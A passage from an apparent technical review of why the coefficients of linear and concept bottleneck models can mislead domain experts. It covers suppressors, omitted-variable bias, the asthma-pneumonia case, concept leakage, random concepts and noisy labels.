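Each entry of a is the covariance between one input and the model's output. In the example with two sensors, the output is s, so x₂ gets a value of zero. However, for a least-squares model, these covariances equal those between each input and the target, so a scientist who interprets them is looking at marginal associations, which can be computed without a model.

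Wilming, Budding and colleagues used the same design to test other ways of measuring which inputs matter. They generated 100 datasets of small images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. They then used the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing, to measure how well each method ranked pixels related to the class above the rest. Even when the classifiers were almost always right, LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simple linear model around it, scored only about 0.6. Shuffling one input at a time, which Fenogli and colleagues used to check their ranking of coefficients for boron compounds, also scored about 0.6, while the covariance method scored close to 1.

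Shuffling a suppressor makes the predictions worse because the shuffled values no longer cancel the noise. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues proved this for a model with two inputs whose noise is correlated. A concept with no relation to the target can therefore look important by both its coefficient and a shuffling test.

The ranking of methods in these tests depends partly on how importance is defined. Wilming, Budding and colleagues count an input as important only if it is statistically associated with the target, which is exactly what covariance measures in their linear data. They also say that it's hard to estimate how much suppressors affect explanations in practice, and recommend simulations that resemble the data in question. The problem also affects non-linear models. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*,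 adapted the covariance method to non-linear classifiers and reduced the importance wrongly given to suppressors in artificial images.

### Whether a suppressor's weight is wrong

One can reply that nothing is wrong with the weight itself, since the blood pressure model does subtract something for each year of age and would predict worse if it didn't. Rudin holds that an explanation should describe how the model works, and the weight does so exactly. Wilming, Budding and colleagues accept that knowing which inputs influence a model can be useful, for instance to find faults.

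Saying that a model "uses" a concept is ambiguous. Haufe and colleagues (2026) describe a hiring model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be exploiting a link between sex and job performance, or it may be removing an irrelevant difference between the sexes from another input, such as a test score, so that its output no longer depends on sex. In the second case, setting the weight to zero to make the model fairer would make it less fair. We can tell the two cases apart only by looking at how the variables in the data are related.

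For a CBM, the weight does tell us how the prediction changes when a person edits one concept score and leaves the others alone. In the blood pressure example, raising the age score by ten years lowers the predicted risk. When real people grow older, however, their blood pressure rises too, and on average the two effects on predicted risk cancel out. Medical knowledge usually concerns real people, so an expert who objects to the negative sign is misreading the weight as the change in risk when real people age. Haufe and colleagues conclude that experts cannot straightforwardly use their knowledge to validate or invalidate a model in this way.

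### Missing concepts

Suppressors mislead although all the relevant variables are in the model. A different error arises when one of them is missing. Suppose that the target depends on two concepts,

y = b₁c₁ + b₂c₂ + noise

but the model includes only c₁. Let δ be the average change in c₂ when c₁ rises by one unit. Least squares then gives c₁ the coefficient

b₁ + b₂δ

The same relation linked marginal slopes to coefficients in the solubility data, but here nobody has measured c₂. The extra term, b₂δ, is called omitted-variable bias. A larger sample makes the estimate of the sum more precise but cannot separate its two parts.

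The bias can make a helpful concept look harmful. Suppose y is a patient's recovery and c₁ is the dose of a drug that helps, with b₁ = 0.3. The missing concept is illness severity, which slows recovery, with b₂ = −1. Doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, so δ = 0.5. The coefficient on the dose is then 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so a pharmacologist would suspect an error in the model.

The bias can also produce the sign that everyone expects. Suppose c₁ is the dose of a vitamin supplement that experts believe improves fitness but that has no effect (b₁ = 0). People who take more of it also exercise more (δ = 0.5), and exercise improves fitness (b₂ = 1). If the model omits exercise, the supplement gets a coefficient of +0.5. This matches the experts' belief, so they have no particular reason to look for the missing concept.

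The bias disappears only if the missing concept has no effect on the target or does not vary with c₁. If researchers assign the drug dose at random, severity no longer varies with dose, so δ is zero and the coefficient is 0.3. When the model contains other concepts, δ is the change in the missing concept with those others held fixed, so adding a concept can make the bias smaller or larger.

Researchers can sometimes detect that a concept is missing. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its approach with a traveller who believes that the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. The traveller expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks, but going down into the ocean shortens both. The traveller can't explain this until they add depth to their list of concepts.

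To find such contradictions, they compare the named concepts of a CBM with a linear head to unnamed features extracted from the same data. They look for a feature whose relations to two concepts contradict the relation between those concepts. For example, two concepts may oppose each other although both fall as the feature rises. The comparison gives more weight to directions in the data that affect the prediction. In 50 simulations of a round Earth and 50 of a flat one, the measure of contradiction was higher for the round Earth, where depth distorts the other two concepts. A version that ignored the prediction task did not distinguish between the two.

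A low value on this measure doesn't rule out omitted-variable bias. In the supplement example, exercise rises with supplement use and improves fitness, so there is no contradiction to detect. The bias requires only that the missing concept affects the target and varies with a concept in the model.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The pneumonia model that Lipton describes, in which asthma lowered the predicted risk of death, came from a project in the mid-1990s. Caruana (2017), a machine-learning researcher at Microsoft who worked on the project, says that about 10% of pneumonia patients die, and that the team wanted to predict which patients were at low risk and could go home with antibiotics, and which should be admitted to hospital. Neural networks were the most accurate of the several methods they compared.

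The asthma pattern was among the readable rules that another method produced. Lipton mentions aggressive treatment, and Caruana also notes that asthma patients tend to seek care sooner and that doctors often moved them to intensive care. According to the conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the model might have recommended sending them home, without the care that had lowered their risk. The neural networks had learned from the same data, but nobody could inspect them for this pattern or others like it. The team decided that the networks were not safe to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead.

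In the formula, the missing concept is treatment, which lowers the risk of death and is more intensive for patients with asthma. Adding it to the model would not have solved the problem, because the hospital needed a prediction before deciding on treatment. Deleting asthma and refitting would not have solved it either, because part of the asthma coefficient would have shifted to correlated concepts, such as wheezing. Setting the asthma coefficient to a medically sensible value without refitting avoids this, but the value then comes from the doctors and not from the data.

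The case is the best argument for comparing coefficients with domain knowledge. Ordinary testing could not have exposed the problem, because the test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients. Caruana (2022) notes that predicting such patterns raises a model's test score. A later readable model also assigned a lower risk to patients with a history of chest pain or heart disease. Caruana considers that model good for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen under existing care, but thinks it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. The disagreement with medical knowledge led people to ask how the data had come about, and what they learned ruled out using the unrepaired model to choose treatments.

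### Reading every coefficient as a causal effect

Even when researchers choose their variables carefully, only some of a regression's coefficients can usually be read as causal effects. In 2013 the epidemiologists Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland coined the term "Table 2 fallacy" for reading all the coefficients as the same kind of effect. The name refers to the second table in many medical papers, which lists every coefficient in the model.

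Suppose that body weight, narrowing of the knee joint and pain are related as follows, with weight and narrowing measured in standard deviations:

- One more unit of weight increases narrowing by 0.6 and increases pain directly by 0.1.
- One more unit of narrowing increases pain by 0.5.

A regression of pain on narrowing and weight gives narrowing a coefficient of 0.5 and weight a coefficient of 0.1. The 0.5 is the whole effect of narrowing, because the regression controls for weight, the only common cause of narrowing and pain. The 0.1 is only part of the effect of weight, because weight also causes pain by narrowing the joint. That adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the whole effect is 0.4. A doctor who used the coefficient to advise a patient on losing weight would underestimate the benefit by three quarters.

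The coefficient can even have the wrong sign. Suppose some patients have an old, unrecorded knee injury that is unrelated to weight, and one more standard deviation of injury increases narrowing by 0.6 and pain by 0.4. The regression coefficients are now 0.875 for narrowing and −0.125 for weight. Among patients with equally narrow joints, the lighter ones are more likely to have had an injury, which adds to their pain, so extra weight seems to protect the knee. Dropping narrowing from the model would restore the correct coefficient of 0.4 for weight. Including a concept can therefore distort a causal reading, just as leaving one out can. Accuracy doesn't show which has happened, because the model with narrowing predicts pain better even though its coefficient for weight is wrong.

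This mistake is easy to make with CBMs because the linear head treats all concepts alike. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that diagnoses lung cancer from the concepts "smoker" and "cough". Smoking causes cancer, which causes coughing. Both concepts can get the positive coefficient that a doctor would expect, but stopping a cough doesn't prevent cancer.

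### Causal versions of concept bottleneck models

Some researchers have tried to build causal assumptions into the CBM. Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, deal with confounders that affect both the image and the concept labels. They found that 112 of the 312 attributes in the bird data could be predicted better from the photograph than from the species. This might be due to noise, or to something in the picture that influenced the labels but was unrelated to the species.

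Bahadori and Heckerman adapt an idea from economics. To isolate the part of a variable that a disturbance has not affected, economists predict the variable from an instrument, which is something unrelated to the disturbance. Bahadori and Heckerman use the target as the instrument. They replace each concept label with the concept's average value across inputs with the same target, such as the average wing colour rating for a species. They then train a network to estimate these averages from the image, and a second stage to predict the target from the estimates.

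In simulations, the concept scores of an ordinary CBM remained biased however much data the researchers used. The new method came closer to the true concepts, but recovered them fully only when the disturbance and the target affected the concepts in entirely separate ways. On the bird photographs, Bahadori and Heckerman report better predictions and a more accurate ranking of the concepts by importance.

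The method assumes that the target causes the concepts, which in turn cause the image, and that the disturbance is unrelated to the target. This is plausible for birds, since a bird's species determines its wing colour. It doesn't fit solubility, where a molecule's properties determine the target, or the pneumonia case, where the disturbing factor, treatment, directly affects who dies. The averaging also works poorly with few classes. If the target is yes or no, each concept has only two averages, so all the corrected concepts become rescaled copies of the target and their coefficients can't be interpreted separately.

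De Felice and colleagues instead arrange the concepts in a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, and compute each variable as a weighted sum of its direct causes. In the lung cancer example, arrows would run from smoking to cancer and from cancer to coughing, so correcting the cough score would not change the prediction for cancer.

To obtain the graph, De Felice and colleagues first run an algorithm that searches the data for a suitable one. Observational data often don't determine the direction of an arrow, so they use a language model, supplied with relevant documents, to choose a direction or delete the connection. They query it ten times and take the most frequent answer. To test the procedure, they generated data from published networks whose true arrows are known. The table counts the wrong connections. The baseline is a standard CBM, in which every concept points directly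 to the target.

| Network | True connections | Wrong: standard CBM | Wrong: data only | Wrong: data and language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (lung disease) | 8 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs (cell signalling) | 17 | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| Insurance | 52 | 74 | 19 | 18 |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 46 | 78 | 13 | 10 |
| Hailfinder (severe weather) | 66 | 117 | 22 | 22 |

Most of the improvement over the standard CBM comes from the search algorithm, except on the cell-signalling network. The language model adds little on the three largest networks. Since all five networks were published between 1988 and 2005, it may also have reproduced some of the answers from its training data.

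The causal models predicted about as accurately as standard networks. In a test with coloured digits, all the odd digits were green in the training images, and all the even digits were green in the test images. The colour misled every model, including the causal one, when it had to tell odd from even. When the researchers gave the models the correct digit, the causal model improved the most and reached about 90% accuracy. The search algorithm had connected colour with oddness, but the language model had deleted the connection.

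That deletion helps prediction, but it limits what a later comparison with domain knowledge can show. The model doesn't use colour because information from a language model had already ruled it out as a cause of a number being odd, so agreement on this point is not independent evidence from the data. The graph also leaves out hidden common causes, such as the old knee injury. De Felice and colleagues leave these to future work.

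A separate network computes the weights anew for each input, which lets the model approximate non-linear relationships, though it is not claimed to have found the true equations that connect the concepts. A concept can therefore have a positive weight for one patient and a negative weight for another, so there is no single coefficient to compare with the medical literature.

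## Whether concept scores measure what their names say

Correlated concepts, suppressors and missing concepts can make a coefficient misleading even when every concept score is exact. In most CBMs the scores are inexact because a neural network estimates them, and only the network's training makes a score correspond to the concept it is named after. If the score called logP partly measures molecular size, its coefficient partly describes the effect of size. A chemist who compares that coefficient with what is known about logP is therefore not testing the effect of logP alone, whether or not the signs match.

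### How a score comes to carry the answer

Leakage is easiest to see in joint training. Suppose a CBM for knee X-rays has the concept "bone spur" but not "narrow joint space", although a narrow joint space also raises the arthritis grade. The image still shows the joint space, so the network that estimates the concepts can let it affect the bone spur probability. For knees without bone spurs, where the probability should be low, the network can output 0.1 when the joint space is normal and 0.3 when it is narrow. Both values count as "no bone spur", so concept accuracy stays the same, but the head can raise the grade for the knees that score 0.3.

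Joint training settles on such a code whenever it lowers the total loss. With the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, a score of 0.3 for an absent concept gives a loss of 0.36, and a score of 0.1 gives 0.11. The training loss multiplies the difference of 0.25 by λ. At λ = 1, the code therefore has to reduce the loss on the grades by more than 0.25 per affected knee, compared with only 0.0025 at λ = 0.01.

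A small calculation shows what happens to the coefficient. Suppose the grade depends on spurs with a coefficient of 0.5 and on narrowing with a coefficient of 1, and that spurs and narrowing are unrelated and equally variable. Suppose also that the score equals the true value for spurs plus 0.2 times the value for narrowing. Least squares then gives the score a coefficient of

(0.5 + 0.2 × 1) / (1 + 0.2²) = 0.67

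The coefficient still has the right sign but is a third too large. In this simple case, leakage helps training most when it shifts the score in the direction in which the concept already moves the grade, so the sign tends to stay correct. If a concept has no effect of its own, there is no such direction, and the network can encode a narrow joint as either a higher or a lower score. The head adapts to either, so the sign of the coefficient depends on arbitrary factors such as the starting weights.

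Two 2021 papers, described in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), identified the problem soon after Koh and colleagues published their design. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect an output, and found that a network can predict a concept accurately while relying on unrelated features. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that soft scores let the head exploit information about the target or other concepts.

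*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) connects these findings, and a 2022 paper by Havasi and colleagues, to one condition. Leakage occurs when the input contains information about the target that the true concepts lack, as it normally does in practice. Havasi and colleagues added a second path beside the concepts, meant to carry this extra information.

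Sequential training does not prevent leakage, even though the target has no influence on the concept scores. A network may give a knee a spur probability of 0.3 because the joint space is narrow and narrow joints often have spurs. The head can then learn to use the 0.3 as a sign of narrowing. Mahinpei and colleagues found that sequentially trained models leak about as much as jointly trained ones, and that yes-or-no scores also leak, though less.

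### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, showed leakage in a small artificial task. The task has two yes-or-no concepts, and the target is "yes" if at least one is present. They trained a hard CBM independently and two soft CBMs jointly, one with λ = 1 and one with λ = 0.01, and plotted the scores for the first concept. In the hard CBM, the scores formed two groups, one for present and one for absent. At λ = 1, these groups split further according to the other concept and the target. At λ = 0.01, the scores followed the target more closely than they followed the concept they were named after. With a cut-off of 0.5, the hard CBM and the soft CBM with λ = 1 had nearly the same concept accuracy.

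Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, written I(a; b), which is how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. The entropy H(y) is the total uncertainty about the target. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

where ĉᵢ is the concept score and cᵢ the true value. If the true presence of bone spurs removes 20% of the uncertainty about the grade and the bone-spur score removes 50%, the CTL is 0.3. A second measure, interconcept leakage (ICL), compares pairs of concepts in the same way. It is positive when two scores reveal more about each other than the two true concepts do.

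They compared these measures with how well the head performs when it receives the true value of every concept instead of its score. In a model without leakage, the head should then do as well as one trained on true values. Two models with linear heads predicted whether at least two of three concepts were present. Both classified about 99% of cases correctly and got more than 99% of the concepts right. Given the true concept values, one model lost no accuracy and the other lost 30 percentage points. On images of coloured three-dimensional shapes, two models with more complex heads got essentially every concept and class right, but the accuracy of one fell to about 33% when it received the true values.

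The linear case matters most for anyone who reads coefficients. The second model's coefficients predicted the target almost perfectly from its own scores but badly from the real concepts, so they did not describe how the target depends on those concepts. A reader could not have detected this from the model's accuracy on either the target or the concepts.

Across eight settings, the correlation between CTL and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, compared with −0.06 to 0.82 for an older measure. CTL's correlation was lowest for skin lesions, one of the two real datasets, so it is only a rough guide. CTL is also calculated for one score at a time, so it can miss information that scores carry only in combination. Because CTL is a difference, poor measurement can hide leakage. A score that measures its concept badly loses information about the target, and a leak of the same size brings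 the difference back to zero.

Makonnen and colleagues avoid these two weaknesses by taking all concepts together and asking how much the scores add once the true concepts are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

To estimate leakage, they train one model to predict the target from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores. The estimate is how much better the second model predicts the target. In artificial data with a known amount of leakage, the estimate generally rose and fell with the true amount, most reliably when they used boosted decision trees. Some estimates were negative, though leakage itself cannot be, which shows how noisy the estimates can be. Both measures need true concept values, which few users of CBMs built without hand labelling have.

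### What increases leakage

Parisini and colleagues used their measures to look for causes of leakage. Increasing λ, the weight on the concept loss, reduced leakage but never eliminated it. When λ was very high, leakage increased again on the images of shapes. On the three-concept task, only three of five training runs exceeded 90% accuracy once λ reached 10.

Models that passed on log-odds also leaked more than models that passed on probabilities. Probabilities of 0.01% and 1% both mean "absent", and the concept loss is nearly the same for both, but they are 4.6 units apart on the log-odds scale. That difference can carry other information to the head. Parisini and colleagues consider an unbounded scale suitable for continuous concepts, which would include most molecular properties.

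Incomplete concept sets had a strong effect on leakage. The researchers removed one of the three concepts in the artificial task, kept only 22 of the 112 bird attributes, and made similar cuts in three other datasets. The best accuracy that a head could reach from the remaining true concepts fell from about 100% to between 66% and 84%. When they trained CBMs at three values of λ on each dataset, the models with missing concepts leaked more in 14 of 15 comparisons. At low λ, the accuracy of these models hardly fell because the scores of the remaining concepts carried the missing information, so a modeller who saw only the accuracy would not have known that concepts were missing.

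Leakage makes omitted-variable bias harder to reason about. In an ordinary regression, a missing concept biases a coefficient only to the extent that it correlates with the concepts in the model. With leakage, training can create that correlation by making the score for one concept vary with the missing concept, even if the two are unrelated in the world.

A linear head can cause leakage. Suppose two chemical groups are harmless separately but toxic together. A linear head cannot represent this, because it adds a fixed amount for each group. The concept network can compensate by giving the first group a higher score when the second is also present. Parisini and colleagues tested the general effect by adding products of concepts to the targets of three artificial datasets. A linear head trained on the true concepts reached only 69% to 86% accuracy, and CBMs with linear heads leaked more in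 seven of nine comparisons. Increasing the weight on the concept loss usually did not offset this. If the true relationship is not linear, a linear head makes the scores harder to interpret. On the bird and skin-lesion data, a linear head on true concepts was already almost perfect, so they could not run this test there.

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) replaces the linear head with one that passes each concept score through a learned curve made of straight segments, with one curve for each pair of concept and class, and adds up the results. It also adds a version of CTL to the training loss. The paper reports the best balance of accuracy, concept detection and leakage among the methods it compares. A scientist can still check whether each curve rises or falls as domain knowledge predicts, and can also check its shape.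 But because the head only adds up separate effects, it can represent toxicity that levels off at high doses but not two groups that are toxic only together, which is the kind of relationship Parisini and colleagues added.

In an early version of the model, which classified news articles with pictures, the scores that matched their concept labels worst also leaked the most information about the target. The labels came from other models, which rated how similar each text and picture was to a concept's description. Low leakage in this study therefore means that a score adds little information to those ratings, and the ratings themselves may not measure the concept.

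### Accurate models with meaningless concepts

Accuracy does not show that a model uses its concepts properly, because a model with meaningless concepts can also predict well. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, using three sets of photographs and one of artificial images. They kept a trained network fixed and replaced each concept with a random weighted sum of the network's activations, the numbers in its inner layer. Then they trained an ordinary sparse linear head on these random scores. Accuracy rose with the number of random scores and approached that of the original network. Models with real concepts, taken from labelled images or from CLIP and an object detector, did only marginally better than models with the same number of random scores.

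The reason is simple algebra. Suppose the network represents an image by two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and the answer is a₁. Two random scores might be

r₁ = 2a₁ + a₂

r₂ = a₁ − a₂

Their sum is 3a₁, so a linear head with a weight of 1/3 on each score recovers the answer exactly. If r₁ were named "polar surface area", that concept would have a positive coefficient in a perfect model. The random draw was equally likely to produce −r₁, which would have made the coefficient negative without changing the predictions. A random score therefore gets the expected sign about half the time.

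Real networks have hundreds or thousands of activations, but these usually vary in far fewer independent ways. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that if the activations lie in a flat space with m dimensions, m random scores are enough to reconstruct them, so a linear head can reproduce the original network's predictions. If the space is curved, the number of scores needed still depends mainly on m and only weakly on the number of activations.

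*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* tried Roman law terms as concepts, as well as random strings. With either set, a purely linear CBM exceeded 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes, and one explanation for a picture listed "jurisprudentes" first. The paper proposes estimating the concepts with a small non-linear network, which makes accuracy depend on which concepts the modeller chose. But this network learns to match a vision-language model's ratings, so the remedy does not ensure that a score measures the concept it is named after.

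The study also proposes a check that needs no training. It turns a vision-language model's ratings of an image into a probability distribution over the concepts and calculates the entropy. Relevant concepts should give low entropy, because only a few of them fit any one image. The check can identify a list of concepts unrelated to the images, but it cannot detect when the scores for two relevant concepts each measure the other concept.

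### Concepts learned from other images or from other models

Schmalwasser and colleagues then examined the concept scores directly. They used artificial pictures with known concepts, each showing a single object with a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square. The task was to sort the pictures into 36 classes. They trained concept scores in eight ways and tested each set with two heads. One was the usual head, trained on the scores, and the other used the correct rule for getting from the true concepts to the class. If the scores measure the concepts, the correct rule should work on them.

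| How the researchers trained the concept scores | Concept accuracy | Learned head | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, correct labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects per image, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects per image, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Very different images, such as abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% random label errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
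| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 (an image model) | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO (an object detector) | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned head was almost perfectly accurate in every model. The correct rule's accuracy fell to 21% when the concepts came from dissimilar images, and to 4% when an object detector had supplied the labels, barely above the 2.8% expected from guessing. In those two models, the learned head must differ substantially from the correct rule, since both use the same scores. A scientist who set the coefficients to the values the theory requires would have made these models far less accurate.

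Concept accuracy was not a reliable guide either. The scores trained on several objects that all share a concept were right only 70% of the time, yet the correct rule worked on 99% of images. The model had found almost the right direction among the activations for each concept, so it probably ranked the images well but set the threshold between "present" and "absent" in the wrong place. A misplaced threshold matters little for interpreting a coefficient. With the object detector's labels, concept accuracy was 85%, but the correct rule worked on only 4% of images. The detector, Grounding DINO, had learned from natural photographs and often failed to detect concepts in simple shapes on a white background. Most concepts are absent from any one image, so a model that often misses concepts can still be right most of the time.

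The failure with unlike images could affect any post-hoc CBM that learns its concepts from another image collection, as the skin-lesion model of Yuksekgonul and colleagues did. Two collections of skin-lesion images resemble each other more than abstract patterns resemble coloured shapes, so that model's concept scores may well be accurate. Confirming this would require concept labels for the lesion images used in the task.

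Schmalwasser and colleagues offer a warning sign that needs no such labels. They train a simple classifier to tell the two collections apart from the network's activations. If its error rate is ε, their measure of the difference is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. A result from learning theory bounds the error on the task images by the error on the original images plus half this difference, plus terms that are small if the concept means the same thing in both collections and there are enough images. The measure's correlation with the actual loss of concept accuracy was over 0.9 among the artificial image sets and over 0.85 for bird photographs and a general collection of labelled images. These results cover only a few collections, and a classifier can also separate two collections by something harmless, such as the background colour.

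### When labelling errors cancel

In the table's row with random errors, a quarter of the labels were wrong, but the scores were still right 98% of the time and the correct rule worked almost perfectly. CLIP's labels were slightly more accurate than the ones with random errors, but the scores trained on CLIP's labels were much worse.

The explanation lies in how a linear concept score learns. Training adjusts the weight on each activation until the remaining errors no longer have any tendency to rise or fall with that activation. Suppose the labels contain mistakes. The trained score is still the best one for the true concept if, for every activation,

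average of (label given − true label) × activation = 0

Schmalwasser and colleagues contrast a tired annotator, who marks boats at random in pictures that contain none, with a model that reports a boat whenever a picture contains water. The annotator's mistakes raise the weight on any activation about as often as they lower it, so they average out over enough images. The model's mistakes all occur alongside the activations that respond to water, so training raises the weights on those activations. The "boat" score then partly measures water, and training on more images labeled the same way makes this more certain.

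Random mistakes can still affect the size of a coefficient. If an annotator flips a quarter of the labels regardless of their value, the average label is 0.75 where the concept is present and 0.25 where it is absent. A score fitted to these labels by least squares has half the range it would have with correct labels, so the head's coefficient must be twice as large to make the same predictions. The coefficient's sign and the ranking of images by score do not change.

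Schmalwasser and colleagues correlated real labelling models' errors with the activations to check which kind of mistake the models make. CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO all made systematic errors on the artificial images and on the first 50 attributes of the bird data. Randomly flipped labels showed no such pattern. The researchers suggest ranking labelling models by their average correlation. On the artificial images, however, Grounding DINO had the lowest average (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3) but by far the worst result with the correct rule. The size of the errors, and which concepts and activations they affect, evidently matter more than small differences in the average.

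Language models that label molecules can fail in the same way. If a model overestimates the polar surface area of large molecules, its "polar surface area" score partly measures size. In AutoMolCo, each coefficient applies to the language model's estimate of a property. The coefficient's sign may agree with chemistry because the estimates are accurate, or because their errors follow the same textbook associations a chemist relies on.

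### Noise in the scores themselves

Random errors average out when a network learns a concept from many labels. They do not average out when the head receives a noisy number for each input, as it does when a modeller uses a language model's answers directly as concept scores. Suppose the score equals the true value plus random noise, the true value has a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of s. If the model has only this concept, least squares shrinks the true coefficient b to

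b / (1 + s)

The noise adds variation to the score that is unrelated to the target, so the target changes less, on average, per unit of score. More data makes the estimate of this smaller change more precise but doesn't bring it closer to b.

A second concept makes matters worse. Let the two true concepts have a correlation of r and coefficients b₁ and b₂, and let only the first score be noisy. Least squares then gives

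w₁ = b₁ (1 − r²) / (1 − r² + s)

w₂ = b₂ + b₁ r s / (1 − r² + s)

The first coefficient shrinks towards zero, and the second gains r times the amount the first loses. A noisy concept is partly missing from the model, and correlated concepts act as proxies for the missing part, as in omitted-variable bias.

Suppose that solubility falls by 0.6 with each standard deviation of oiliness and rises by 0.1 with each standard deviation of flexibility when oiliness stays the same, and that oiliness and flexibility have a correlation of 0.8. These numbers are invented, but the pattern resembles that of rotatable bonds in Delaney's equation. The flexibility score is exact in every row of the table.

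| Correlation of the oiliness score with true oiliness | Coefficient on oiliness | Coefficient on flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | −0.60 | +0.10 |
| 0.95 | −0.46 | −0.01 |
| 0.90 | −0.36 | −0.09 |
| 0.70 | −0.15 | −0.26 |

Even a score with a correlation of 0.95 reverses the sign of the other coefficient. At 0.70, a level that many of AutoMolCo's labels did not reach, flexibility looks more important than oiliness. The coefficient with the wrong sign belongs to the concept that the model measures perfectly, so checking that concept's accuracy alone would not reveal the problem.

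The error can also make a model appear to agree with domain knowledge. Noise in one concept pushes the coefficients of correlated concepts towards their marginal associations, much as a strong ridge penalty does. A chemist who knows that flexible molecules are usually less soluble would find the negative signs this produces in the lower rows reassuring.

A well-trained concept network makes a different kind of error, which need not distort the coefficients. Suppose each score is the concept's average true value among all inputs that look the same to the network. Such a score varies less than the true concept, whereas a score with added noise varies more. If the concepts are complete and their effects are linear, the average target for those inputs is exactly the weighted sum of the scores, with the true coefficients as weights. A head trained on these scores can then recover the right coefficients,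 even if individual scores are often wrong. The typical error of half a standard deviation in the arthritis model of Koh and colleagues therefore does not by itself imply that its coefficients are too small.

This favourable case requires strong conditions. The network must have learned from correct labels without memorising its training images, no relevant concept may be missing, and the true relationship must be linear. Parisini and colleagues identified missing concepts and non-linear relationships as two of the causes of leakage. When either is present, the head can improve its predictions by using information in the scores beyond the concepts themselves.

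### Whether some leakage is harmless

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers have been wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. Concept sets are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only the concepts will predict poorly, and few people will use it. On bird photographs with only 22 concepts, an independently trained CBM with almost no leakage identified 48% of the birds correctly. A hybrid model, whose head also received 500 unnamed numbers from the image, identified 73%. Its concept scores were almost as accurate as the first model's.

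Espinosa Zarlenga proposes allowing leakage and calls it benign if the representation contains all the information about the target that the concepts lack, and if the information about each concept is in the part that changes when a person corrects that concept. To encourage this, the training loss includes the model's error on the target after all concept scores have been replaced with true values. With this addition, several leaky models that had responded badly to corrections responded well. Even an ordinary network with no training on concepts developed units that tracked the 22 concepts fairly well, with an average AUC of 81%, because training had repeatedly set those units to the concepts' true values.

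In one experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the linear heads of the hybrid and stricter models by listing the five inputs with the largest weights in each, for every bird species. On average, the two lists shared 4.31 of five concepts. Lists from two stricter models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45, while lists from the stricter model and a hybrid without the added loss shared only 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why we should call the stricter model interpretable but not the hybrid.

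For someone who wants to read coefficients, the result is encouraging but incomplete. It shows that both heads rely most on the same concepts, but not whether the sizes of their weights match or whether their smaller and negative weights do. The stricter model is also a doubtful standard, because it lacks most of the bird attributes and its own coefficients suffer from omitted-variable bias. The unnamed numbers might even reduce that bias if they contain the information that the 22 concepts lack, because the head could then weight that information separately instead of attributing its effect to the concepts.

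But each concept's coefficient must now be interpreted with 500 unnamed inputs held fixed. If some of those inputs partly encode beak shape, the coefficient on "hooked beak" compares birds whose beak shapes already partly match. An ornithologist has no basis for predicting that coefficient's sign. Leakage inside a named score is worse, because the coefficient then applies to a mixture of the concept and the leaked information, which nobody can separate by looking at the weights.

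Espinosa Zarlenga also objects that critics rarely define the interpretability that leakage is supposed to damage, which makes their claim impossible to test. This is a fair criticism of the general claim, but comparing coefficients with domain knowledge specifically requires each score to represent the concept that the knowledge is about. Leakage clearly violated this requirement in Parisini and colleagues' linear example, where accuracy fell by 30 points once the model received true concept values.

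*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, proves that a model can meet the second condition exactly and come arbitrarily close to meeting the first, yet still make much worse predictions after someone corrects a concept score. The head has learned how concept scores and unnamed numbers occur together, including the mistakes in the scores. Correcting a score without changing the unnamed numbers can therefore produce a combination that did not occur in training.

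They also tested the effect of a person correcting only some of the concepts. They drew 80 sets of 50 attributes from the bird data, trained hybrid models on each, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's added loss, correcting all 50 concepts helped slightly on average, but in 91.2% of the sequences, predictions were at some point worse than with no corrections. Adding another loss term, which penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse, lowered this figure to 51.4% and left accuracy at about 78%. The average worst-case harm was small in both cases, and harm was more common when the chosen attributes lacked more information about the species.

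Correcting a single concept is close to what a coefficient describes, but a correction that worsens the prediction does not prove that the coefficient is wrong. Two scores may contain errors that offset each other, and correcting only one then makes the prediction worse even in a model with the right coefficients. Good performance after every concept is corrected is also not enough to justify reading a model's coefficients one by one, because models trained for that performance can still respond badly to changes in one concept.

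## How much evidence agreement provides
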